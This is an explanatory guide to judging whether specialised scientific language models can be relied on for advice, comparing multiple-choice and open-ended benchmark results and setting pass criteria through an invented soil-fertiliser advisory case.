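# How to evaluate whether a specialised language model can be relied on for scientific advice

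## Specialised scientific models and what it means to rely on one

A specialised scientific language model is a language model that its developers have trained further on texts or questions from one scientific field. A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Few teams can afford to train a model from scratch, so they take an already trained one, called the base model, and continue its training on their own field, such as astronomy, fusion physics or agriculture. General-purpose models, including the strongest current public systems, have not had this further training in a single field.

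Developers often cite a high score on a multiple-choice test when they present a specialised model, but users type their own questions and read paragraphs in reply. Relying on the model means acting on some of those replies without first checking each one, which goes further than some developers propose. *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) includes factual queries among the suitable uses of AstroSage-Llama-3.1-70B, an astronomy model with 70 billion weights, but only if they are verifiable or low-risk.

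### How a general model becomes an astronomy model

AstroSage began as Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta publishes for download. The first stage, continued pretraining, used the same method that originally taught the model language. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The text included about 250,000 preprints from arXiv, the server where astronomers post their papers, along with nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and a collection of textbooks. Training covered this corpus two and a half times and took about 168,000 GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. The team mixed ordinary web text into every pass, because a model trained on only one field tends to lose abilities it had before.

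After this stage, a model can continue a paper well but answers questions poorly, so the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains it on questions paired with answers. Most of AstroSage's astronomy pairs come from the training data of a smaller predecessor with 8 billion weights. In *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) had a language model write more than 11 million pairs from the papers. A language model then marked each pair for correctness, relevance to astronomers, whether it made sense on its own, and overall quality. After checking a small number of the marks by hand, the team kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect marks. The 70-billion-weight model learned from these pairs and from general material on mathematics, code and conversation. De Haan and colleagues put astronomy's share of this training mix at about 30% in their text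 and 22% in their chart.

Any error that the marking missed at this stage became training material, worded as fluently as the rest. A list of what a model was trained on is also poor evidence of what it can state correctly. The team also trained the smaller model on the titles, dates and first authors of its papers, but de Haan and colleagues later found that it could not reliably name a paper's first author from the paper's identifier.

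Some developers add a last stage called merging, which averages the weights of two models that share an ancestor. AstroSage is 85% the fine-tuned astronomy model and 15% Meta's conversational version of Llama. If a weight were 0.20 in the first and 0.40 in the second, a simple weighted average would set it to 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.23. The team used a refinement called DARE-TIES, which takes each model's changes from their common starting point, drops a random part of them, scales up the rest and resolves conflicts of sign before adding them.

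De Haan and colleagues used merging because the smaller model was somewhat weak at conversation and at following style instructions after fine-tuning. Merging fixed much of this and also raised the model's multiple-choice score. To find out why the score rose, they trained another copy, without merging, on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same output format, and it scored nearly as high. The merge had evidently improved the model's skill at answering questions and added little or no astronomy, so a score can rise for reasons unrelated to scientific knowledge.

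Models in other fields are built in much the same way. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA describe Prospero, a model for inertial confinement fusion (the compression of fuel capsules, usually by lasers, until they ignite). Prospero was trained on about 1.3 million documents, then on roughly a million question-and-answer samples, of which 180,253 concerned fusion. Fusion scientists reviewed 650 of the fusion pairs, rewrote many, and rejected nearly a third, keeping 450 they considered rigorous and pertinent.

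Specialising a model can also weaken its general abilities. During an intermediate training run by the Los Alamos team, the model's score on a general science test fell as it trained on more fusion text, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Fine-tuning on broader material restored the score. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this loss of general ability as a standing risk of narrow fine-tuning, and model merging as one remedy.

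### Why an institution would want one

Data control is often the first consideration. An institution that holds a model's weights can run it on its own computers, without sending unpublished measurements or client records elsewhere. De Haan and colleagues give the example of proprietary data from NASA and the US National Science Foundation.

Specialised models can also be cheaper to run. AstroSage matched the leading commercial models of late 2025 on its developers' multiple-choice test, and they estimate that it was 35 to 75 times cheaper to run. They also estimate that it could process the whole astrophysics section of arXiv for about $1,000. Prices change quickly, so the ratio may soon be out of date.

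Fixed weights matter most to an evaluator. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so earlier test results still apply. The provider of a hosted model can change the model without changing its name. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* They could record the model names and settings they had requested, but could not independently verify which version answered.

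A model with fixed weights becomes outdated. The astrophysics papers used to train AstroSage stop at January 2024. Iowa State University Extension's *Interpretation of Soil Test Results* (2013) classed a phosphorus reading of 17 parts per million, measured by a common laboratory method called Bray P1, as "optimum" for corn. Since 2023 the same university has classed it as "low". A model that learned the 2013 classification will keep repeating it.

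All of these advantages come from having the weights of a fairly small model, so an institution can also get them by downloading an open general-purpose model. A specialised model is worth choosing only if it gives better answers in the field, and the two have to be compared to establish that. Radha and colleagues recommend making this comparison before paying for any further training.

### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

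A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, so different models can take the same test. The figure most often quoted is the multiple-choice score, which is the fraction of questions on which the model picks the correct option. An open-ended answer is one the model writes itself, and grading it requires a reference answer that experts have agreed on beforehand. For the fusion benchmark, two researchers independently reviewed each question and its answer. When they disagreed, they discussed the problem and reworded the question or added context. Radha and colleagues avoided multiple choice almost entirely because they held that it measures how well a model selects answers, not how well it generates them.

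Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a particular test. For someone who wants advice, reliability is the share it answers correctly among the questions users will ask, in the words and units they will use. The two can differ widely. Suppose a regional farm advisory service is considering a soil-chemistry model for its advisers, and the model answers 90% of textbook questions correctly but only 60% of questions about a particular farm's soil. On a test made up of 80% textbook questions, it would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If only 30% of the advisers' questions are textbook questions, it would answer 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69% of their questions correctly.

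*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. If the advisers' questions do not resemble the benchmark's, even a perfect estimate of generalised accuracy will not show how well the model answers them.

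The soil-carbon test by Cheng and colleagues shows that models can become much less accurate when only a unit in the question changes. They gave each model a formula for the carbon stored in a layer of soil, which multiplies concentration by density and depth, with a correction for stones and a conversion factor. Soil with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, a density of 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre and a depth of 10 centimetres holds 26 tonnes per hectare. Writing the depth as 100 millimetres does not change the answer. With the formula's own units and no stones, six of the seven models were right in 93% to 100% of cases. When one quantity was given in an equivalent unit, the accuracy of those six fell by 22 to 45 percentage points. The team had switched the models' step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest setting and allowed no calculator, so the same models may well do better in ordinary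 use. A test that used only the formula's own units would have missed the problem.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than a success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They measure whether results repeat, whether they hold when the request is reworded, whether failures are predictable and how severe the failures are. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. In the soil-carbon test, Mistral Medium 3.5 often gave almost the same concentration each time it was asked the same question, but even with extra soil data its estimates were off by 10 grams per kilogram on average, for soils with a median of 18.

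Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Rabanser and colleagues explain that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Confidence can appear as a stated percentage, in wording such as "certainly" or "possibly", or in the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. A model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, in which case its users cannot tell from its confidence which answers to check.

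### What advice needs besides the right fact

Suppose an adviser in Iowa asks the invented model, "The soil test shows 20 ppm phosphorus. How much phosphate should I apply for corn?" Parts per million (ppm) here means the milligrams of phosphorus that a particular laboratory solution extracts per kilogram of soil. Iowa State University Extension's *A General Guide for Crop Nutrient and Limestone Recommendations in Iowa* (2023) therefore has separate scales for different methods, and 20 ppm falls in a different place on each.

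| Laboratory method | Category of 20 ppm for corn | Phosphate to apply (lb P₂O₅ per acre) | Share of applications expected to raise yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bray P1 | Optimum | 67 | about 25% |
| Olsen | High | 0 | about 5% |
| Mehlich-3, measured by ICP | Low | 85 | about 55% |

The answer "20 ppm is optimum, apply 67 pounds" is correct for one row of the table. If the laboratory used the Olsen method, the farmer pays for fertiliser that the crop will almost certainly not need. If it used Mehlich-3 with ICP (an instrument reading of the extract), the crop gets too little. The answer also depends on conditions the adviser did not mention. The scales apply to Iowa soils sampled to a depth of six inches. For wheat, 20 ppm by Bray is "low". In soils of pH 7.3 or above, the Bray method often gives too low a reading, and the guide advises against using it. The 67 pounds replaces what a harvest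 of about 210 bushels per acre removes, at 0.32 pounds a bushel, so a field that yields 180 bushels per acre needs about 58 pounds.

Units can also cause errors. Some laboratories report phosphorus in pounds per acre, which Ohio State University's *Understanding Soil Test Reports for Phosphorus Values* converts to parts per million by dividing by two. A result of 20 pounds per acre is therefore 10 ppm, which is "low" on the Bray test, and the recommended rate rises to 85 pounds of phosphate (P₂O₅). Phosphate is less than half phosphorus by weight, so someone who read the rate as pounds of phosphorus would apply more than twice the recommended amount.

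Even when every condition is known, the answer remains partly uncertain. Repeat measurements in one laboratory vary by about 10%, enough to move a Bray reading of 18 ppm across the line between "optimum" and "low". *Iowa Phosphorus and Potassium Soil-Test Interpretations Were Updated in 2023* (Mallarino, 2023) also reports large differences between laboratories and high variation over short distances within most fields. In the "optimum" category, only about one application in four pays back in yield, and farmers cannot tell from any soil test whether their field will be one of those that benefit. Mallarino accepts that the recommended rate for this category may not be the most profitable, and that growers can reduce it when prices are poor or their land tenure is insecure.

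A good reply to the adviser would ask which method the laboratory used, or give all three rates and explain what decides between them. It would also name the crop, the region and the unit, and acknowledge that extra yield is unlikely at "optimum". The main difficulty is noticing that the adviser left the method out. A multiple-choice version of the question would not test this, because it has to supply the method and the crop for a single option to be correct. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) notes that farm advice in general has to be precise enough to act on, that it depends on soil, climate, crop variety and growth stage, and that mistakes have direct consequences for safety.

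### The four questions for an evaluator

Someone who must decide whether to put such a model in front of advisers has four things to find out.

1. Are its open-ended answers right? For the soil model that means questions like the one above, graded against reference answers that include the conditions and units.
2. How sure is the measured rate? Forty-five right answers out of 50 and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, and the first leaves much more room for luck.
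3. Which errors come with confidence? An adviser may look up an answer that sounds doubtful. A firm "apply 67 pounds" for an Olsen reading gives no reason to look.
4. Do users decide better with the model than without it? Advisers may already know what it gets right and believe it where it is wrong, in which case even a fairly accurate model could leave the farms worse off.

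## What a multiple-choice score says about open-ended answers

AstroSage-70B answered 89.0% of 3,846 multiple-choice questions correctly, about the same as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 (89.4%). On 204 astronomy problems without answer options, it averaged 0.333 out of 1. GPT-OSS 120B, a general-purpose model whose weights OpenAI publishes, scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice test (85.7%) but averaged 0.654 on the open-ended problems, almost twice AstroSage's mark.

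De Haan and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions from review articles they had kept out of AstroSage's training data. They started with 4,425 questions and had a language model remove those that depended on the details of a single article. Letting models reason step by step before answering did not raise most scores, probably because the questions mainly test recall.

The open-ended problems require more calculation. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the 2017 to 2026 exams of a US astronomy Olympiad. The research team includes several of AstroSage's developers. In one problem, the model must calculate the radius of an "atom" in which gravity alone binds an electron to a neutron. Each model answered each problem once. GPT-5 compared each answer with a reference answer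 and marked it 1, 0.5 (partly correct) or 0. The score is the average of these marks.

Nine models appear in both studies.

| Model | Multiple choice, 3,846 questions | Open-ended, 204 problems (average mark) |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage-70B | 89.0% | 0.333 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 0.654 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0% | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5% | 0.260 |
| AstroSage-8B | 81.9% | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 0.017 |
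| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 0.120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.1% | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.3% | 0.034 |

The top five models are within about seven points of each other on multiple choice, but their open-ended marks range from 0.100 to 0.654. The two studies use the same model names but may have tested different versions. Lama and colleagues tested an AstroSage-70B labelled with a date in October 2025, months after de Haan and colleagues had finished theirs. Lama and colleagues also list Llama 3.1 8B without the label for the conversational version, so they may have tested a non-conversational one, which could explain its very low mark.

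The questions behind the 89.0% and the 0.333 differ in content as well as format, so the fall cannot be attributed to removing the options alone. A model that recalls facts well may fail at long calculations in any format. The Olympiad papers are also public, and Lama and colleagues cannot rule out that some models saw them in training. Marking is a smaller concern for the main comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same replies, AstroSage-70B received 0.363 and GPT-OSS 120B received 0.669. However, this second marker raised GPT-OSS 20B from 0.328 to 0.488, so that model's apparent tie with AstroSage is uncertain.

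The table shows that models with similar multiple-choice scores can score very differently on another kind of question in the same field. An evaluator has to ask the same questions with and without the answer options to find out how the options affect the scores.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

An open-ended question may have many correct answers, and the model has to produce one of them. A multiple-choice question lists one correct answer among several wrong ones, so the model only has to pick it out. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that a model can pick out a correct answer without being able to produce one.

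A multiple-choice test might ask the invented soil-chemistry model how many pounds of phosphate per acre a corn harvest of 180 bushels removes, with the options 5, 58, 132 and 580. At 0.32 pounds a bushel, the answer is 58. A model with only a rough idea of fertiliser rates can rule out 5 and 580, which leaves it an even chance of guessing correctly. Another model might misremember the removal rate as 0.40 pounds a bushel and calculate 72. Since 72 isn't an option, it picks the nearest one, 58, and gets full credit. If an adviser asked it the same question without options, it would answer "72 pounds", which is 25% too high.

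In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed this rescue in real replies. On problems where a model's answer without options was far wrong, the model often produced the same wrong value when shown the options, then chose the closest one. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its calculated value was not among the choices.

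The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On held-out items from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the older MMLU, which has four options and draws on human examinations, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo generated the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and machine-written options seem to be easier to spot. This matters to anyone who plans to use a language model to write the wrong options for a test in their own field.

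These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier to find cues in the options. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may ignore the cues.

### The same questions with and without options

Ran and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers on 670 calculation problems from an existing atmospheric-science benchmark. In one run, the model was given four options and returned a letter. In the other, it was given no options and wrote a short program. The team ran the program and accepted a result within 5% of the reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.5% of the problems correctly with options and 60.0% without.

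Some of that difference comes from lucky guesses, and there is a standard correction for them. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, its expected score is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4,

which rearranges to

*k* = (*p* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

Correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's multiple-choice score of 94.5% for guessing gives (0.945 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.927, or 92.7%. To check whether strict marking explained the gap, Ran and colleagues accepted any calculated result within 20% of the reference answer. This raised the score without options to only 61.9%, which is still 30.8 points below the corrected multiple-choice score.

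The correction removes only the effect of blind guessing. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing the options, and can always eliminate two of the four options on the rest, would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. The formula would correct this to 73%, which is still 13 points too high. Using cues in the options or choosing the nearest value inflates the corrected score in the same way.

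The corrected gap ranged from 20 to 39 points across the six models that Ran and colleagues compared. Removing the options also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V4-flash outscored GPT-5.5 with options (88.1% to 80.1%) but scored lower without them (45.8% to 53.0%), even with the generous 20% tolerance.

Errors in the benchmark enlarged these gaps. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, and the team found defects in the answer keys of 19 templates. When a key is wrong, a model that calculates correctly fails the open-ended version but can still pick the option marked correct in the multiple-choice version. Removing the defective templates raised open-ended scores by 6 to 18 points and multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. The remaining gap of 12 to 27 points is a better estimate than the 12 to 39 points that Ran and colleagues give overall, because their range includes results from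 before the removal.

A model that programs badly will lose marks for that when it has to answer in code. On the team's own set of 436 problems, the prose and code scores of models that could program differed by no more than about three points. For the weakest models, the effect of the format is at most the measured gap.

Accuracy drops similarly on medical examination questions, which rely less on calculation. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, once with four options and once without. A separate model compared each free answer with the keyed one. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points. Correcting for guessing lowers the first figure to 76.4%, which still leaves a drop of about 25 points.

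Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only two specialised models, had the largest drops. The table shows them with four general-purpose models (the drops come from unrounded figures).

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 |
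| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |

A hospital choosing by multiple-choice score would prefer MedGemma 27B to Mistral Large 3. Without answer options, MedGemma scores almost nine points below Mistral Large 3 and slightly below GPT-OSS 20B, though it scored well above GPT-OSS 20B on multiple choice.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer options than general-purpose models do. The evidence is thin because it rests on two models from one family, and the pattern does not hold on one of the three benchmarks. On MedBullets, a set of 303 clinical cases written for exam preparation, two general-purpose models, Qwen 3.5 9B (35.3 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (34.7), had the largest drops. MedGemma 27B lost 32.3 points, and MedGemma 4B lost 28.4, about the average for all twelve models.

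Shorter replies are another possible explanation for the drops. The study's token counts, which include both question and reply, show that MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, so it must have written very little working before its free answers. The three models with the largest overall drops (the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B) also had the largest falls in token use, by a factor of about nine or more, while no other model's use fell by as much as a factor of five. The comparison is rough because multiple-choice prompts may have been longer and the counts with options include a fourth benchmark. Even so, some of the apparent dependence on options may come from answering without reasoning first.

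### When the question needs its options

A drop in accuracy when the options are removed counts against the model only if the question can be answered without them, and many multiple-choice questions cannot. One item in the medical study begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Without the options, any true statement about that tooth would be a fair reply, but only one would match the answer key.

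Nananukul and Kejriwal used all the publicly available questions from two of the three benchmarks and a sample of 1,000 from the third, MedMCQA. They report no step that removed questions that cannot stand alone without their options. A language model audited 612 answer keys, but it saw the options with each question, so the audit did not test for this. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 of the grading model's verdicts. This suggests that the model compared answers with the key reliably, but it does not show that the key was the only good answer. The average drop in score was largest on MedMCQA, at about 36 points against 28 or 29 on the other two. MedMCQA asks for single facts, while the other two describe a patient, so its questions may depend more on their options.

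If a quarter of the 2,576 questions had no single answer without their options, and every model failed all of them, the open-ended score of 50.9% would correspond to 50.9 / 0.75 = 67.9% on the remaining questions. The gap between the open-ended score and the corrected multiple-choice score of 76.4% would then shrink from about 25 points to less than 9, provided that the models did equally well on both kinds of question when given the options. The assumption of total failure is extreme, and nobody has measured the true share of such questions in these benchmarks.

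Chandak and colleagues did check their questions, using two annotators to judge whether each one was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. On the 126 that remained from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, accuracy still fell by over 20% across the models, and the best scored about 60%. The ranking of the models also changed. Underspecified questions can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the format, but they do not account for all of it.

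This problem is smaller for questions that ask for a diagnosis, because the answer is one named thing. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 diagnostic cases, revealing the findings over several turns of conversation. Average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without. The true gap may be wider, because a grading model matched free replies to the original options and may have accepted too many. When two resident physicians reviewed a sample of the accepted matches, only 68.7% of their ratings confirmed them. However, a clinically reasonable diagnosis that fitted none of the options counted as wrong, which could make the measured gap too wide.

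The MedGemma models behaved differently in this study. On MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions that both medical studies drew on, the 27B model lost 11.1 points and a newer 4B version lost 10.5, the smallest drops of the seven models. GPT-OSS 20B, which had one of the smaller drops in the other study, lost 27.5 points, the most of any. Fang and colleagues used different instructions, a different grading method and a different selection of cases, so neither result invalidates the other. Together, the results mean that an evaluator cannot assume a specialised model will have a larger or smaller format gap than a general-purpose one.

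### Cases where options do not help

In some studies, at least at first sight, systems do no better on multiple-choice questions than on free-response ones. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on real patient cases that specialists had chosen for their difficulty. Six of the cases appeared in both multiple-choice and free-response form, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in only one format. Ten of these passes were on the free-response version and six on the multiple-choice version, a split that chance could easily produce.

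The grading explains much of this. To pass a multiple-choice case, a system had to choose the right option and also show sound reasoning, so it gained nothing from elimination or a lucky guess. Several of the wrong options were mistakes the systems had made in their own free answers, so the systems were unusually likely to choose them. Six of the ten passes that occurred only without options came from one case, on the cervical spine. Each system answered each version only once, and some verdicts might have changed on a second attempt in the same format. Sharma and colleagues have shown that a verdict on a hard case can depend on the format, but 42 pairs graded in this way are weak evidence of the usual size or direction of the effect.

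In *MMSciBench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 4,482 Chinese high-school problems in mathematics and physics. They used different problems for the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in astronomy. In mathematics, the advantage of multiple choice disappeared once they allowed for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.2% on multiple-choice problems and 47.3% on open-ended ones, but subtracting the 23.9% expected from guessing reduces its multiple-choice score to 39.3%.

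Subtraction alone overcorrects, however, because it would leave a perfect model with 76.1% instead of 100%. The standard formula also divides by the share that guessing cannot supply, and 39.3 / 0.761 gives 51.6%, which is again above the open-ended score. With this change, eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested on mathematics do better with options, some only slightly. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a format gap, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the correction.

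*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides more convincing counterexamples. It tested 15 models on the same 2,400 data-analysis tasks with and without answer options. Every model scored higher overall with options, before any correction for guessing. But options lowered accuracy on some types of task. With options, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52.75% to 40.75% on tasks about cause and effect, and from 53.75% to 45.5% on tasks that asked it to explore data for patterns.

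Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to superficial pattern matching. They made the wrong options by altering the correct analysis, for instance by swapping two variables or changing one parameter. A model that makes a common mistake may then find its own wrong result on the list. In the soil question, a model gets 132, one of the wrong options, if it treats 58 pounds of phosphate as phosphorus and converts it again. A list of options helps a model correct itself when the wrong ones are far from any likely mistake, but it can reinforce an error when they match the mistakes that models make.

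The size of the format gap therefore depends on the model, the questions and how the test's makers wrote the wrong options. An evaluator cannot estimate open-ended accuracy by subtracting 20 or 30 points from a published score.

### Measuring the format gap on one's own questions

The format gap is a model's accuracy with answer options minus its accuracy without them, on the same questions. An institution can use a few hundred questions from its own field to measure this gap for each model it is considering.

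1. Choose questions that make sense alone. Two specialists should read each question without its options and write down an answer. If their answers differ, or if either of them can think of a second good answer, they should reword the question or drop it. They should do this before any model is tested, since dropping only the questions that a model failed would shrink the gap artificially.
2. Write wrong options that reflect real mistakes. For the soil model, these could be the rate for a different laboratory method or a result with a unit error. Then give a model the options without the questions. If it scores well above 25% with four options, the wording gives too much away.
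3. Ask every question in both formats. Each one should go into a new conversation with the same wording and the same reasoning settings, and with equal room for working. The order of the options should vary. Asking each version several times shows how often the answers change for no reason connected with the format.
4. Grade only the final answer in both formats. For the free answers, a second model can decide whether each one agrees with the reference answer, a method called answer matching.
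5. Record the two results for each question side by side. The totals alone hide questions that the model gets right only without options.

Suppose the farm advisory service does this with 200 questions for the invented soil model, with four options each.

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 116 | 56 | 172 |
| Wrong with options | 8 | 20 | 28 |
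| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The model answers 172 of 200 questions correctly (86%) with options and 124 of 200 (62%) without them, so the format gap is 24 points. Correcting the first score for guessing gives (0.86 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 81.3%, which leaves a gap of 19.3 points. Evaluators need a paired significance test to check whether two models' gaps differ by more than chance.

The 62% score is the relevant one for the decision about advisers, although it does not cover questions that omit a needed detail, such as the one about 20 ppm of phosphorus. The gap helps the service choose which models to examine further. If the gap varies widely between candidates, their published multiple-choice scores are a poor basis for a shortlist.

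The model's free answers to the 56 questions it got right only with options are worth reading closely. Some will contain a calculation error that the model corrected when it had the options. Others may give the rate for the wrong laboratory method, or may be defensible, in which case the question needs another review.

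## Setting the pass criteria and building the test questions

The advisory service in the invented case knows that its soil model answers 62% of test questions correctly without being given answer options. Whether that is good enough depends on how the advisers use the answers. The service therefore has to describe that use, and then set the results it requires, before it assembles its main test.

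### Describing the use

One page is enough to record who asks the questions, what they do with the replies, who checks the replies before anyone acts on them, and what a wrong reply costs. In the invented case, 40 advisers in Iowa ask about soil tests, fertiliser and lime. They turn each reply into a recommendation for a farmer, usually on the same day, and nobody else reads it before the farmer orders fertiliser. The advisers open the state guide only when a reply looks odd. At an invented phosphate price of $0.60 a pound, applying 67 unneeded pounds an acre costs the farmer about $40 an acre, or $4,000 on a 100-acre field.

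The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out a formal procedure for this step in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first states the question the model will help to answer. It then defines the model's context of use, which is the model's exact role in the decision, including what other evidence people will consider alongside its output. Next, the company assesses the risk, plans and carries out the tests, reports the results along with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

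The FDA assesses risk from two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely a bad outcome from a wrong decision would be.

FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and all participants in earlier trials were observed as inpatients for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model's output would be the only basis for this decision, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone with a life-threatening reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high, and the overall risk is high. In the second, a manufacturer uses a model to check the fill volume of every vial of an injectable drug from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors,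 so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, and FDA rates the risk as medium.

Risk in this sense depends on how the model is used, so the same model can be high-risk in one office and low-risk in another. The soil model has high influence because its advisers rarely check a reply that looks normal. If they compared every rate with the state guide before passing it on, the model's influence would fall, but the consequence of a wrong rate would stay the same. The description should record what the advisers actually do, because a rule that they must check every reply lowers the risk only if they follow it.

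FDA's procedure is not binding, even on drug companies, and *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* (Drug Discovery News) lists it as a draft "still pending finalization". The agency has since taken a similar approach to medical devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper (reported in Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, August 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) says the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports using these two scales but wants FDA to refine them.

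In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance, applicable to any field, for organisations that test language models with automatically graded questions. As Smith (2026) summarises the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record how they will use the result, which ability they want to measure, and whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. For the advisory service, a published soil-science exam is a proxy, and a sample of the advisers' own questions is close to a direct measure.

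A network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on this draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends settling the purpose of an evaluation before choosing any questions, and reading the questions by hand where possible, but does not explain how to write new ones. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the advisory service needs. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

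### Fixing the pass criteria

FDA wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models but names no figures, so each institution has to choose its own. The invented service will put the soil model in front of its advisers only if the model meets all four of these criteria:

1. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share of acceptable answers is at least 85%.
2. The test shows that the severe-error rate is below 1%.
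3. Fewer than 5% of the high-confidence answers are wrong.
4. The model does no worse than a current general-purpose model on the same questions.

A 95% interval is a range calculated from the test results by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The lower end has to reach 85%, so a model that gets exactly 85% of the test questions right will fail. How far above 85% it must score depends on the number of questions.

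A severe error is a wrong answer that would cause serious harm or cost if someone acted on it. The service has to define "serious", and it chooses a cost of more than $30 an acre or any danger to people, livestock or drinking water. Telling an adviser to apply 67 pounds of phosphate when an Olsen reading calls for none wastes $40 an acre, so it is a severe error. Answering 72 pounds when a harvest removes 58 wastes about $8 an acre, which is an ordinary error.

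If each of the 40 advisers asks 25 questions a week, the model gives 1,000 answers. At a severe-error rate of 1%, about ten of those answers will contain a severe error, and the advisers will catch some of them. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes several hundred test questions, even if the model makes no severe errors on them. The service could demand a rate below 0.1% instead, but it would then need about ten times as many questions.

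The service has to define high confidence in advance, for example as a stated confidence of 90% or more. It also has to name the general-purpose model and version used for comparison, and decide how large a shortfall counts as "worse".

A model can meet some of these criteria without being useful. A model that declines every difficult question will make no severe errors, so the service counts a refusal as unacceptable if the question has an answer. A model that is rarely confident will make few confident errors, so the service also reports how many answers were high-confidence.

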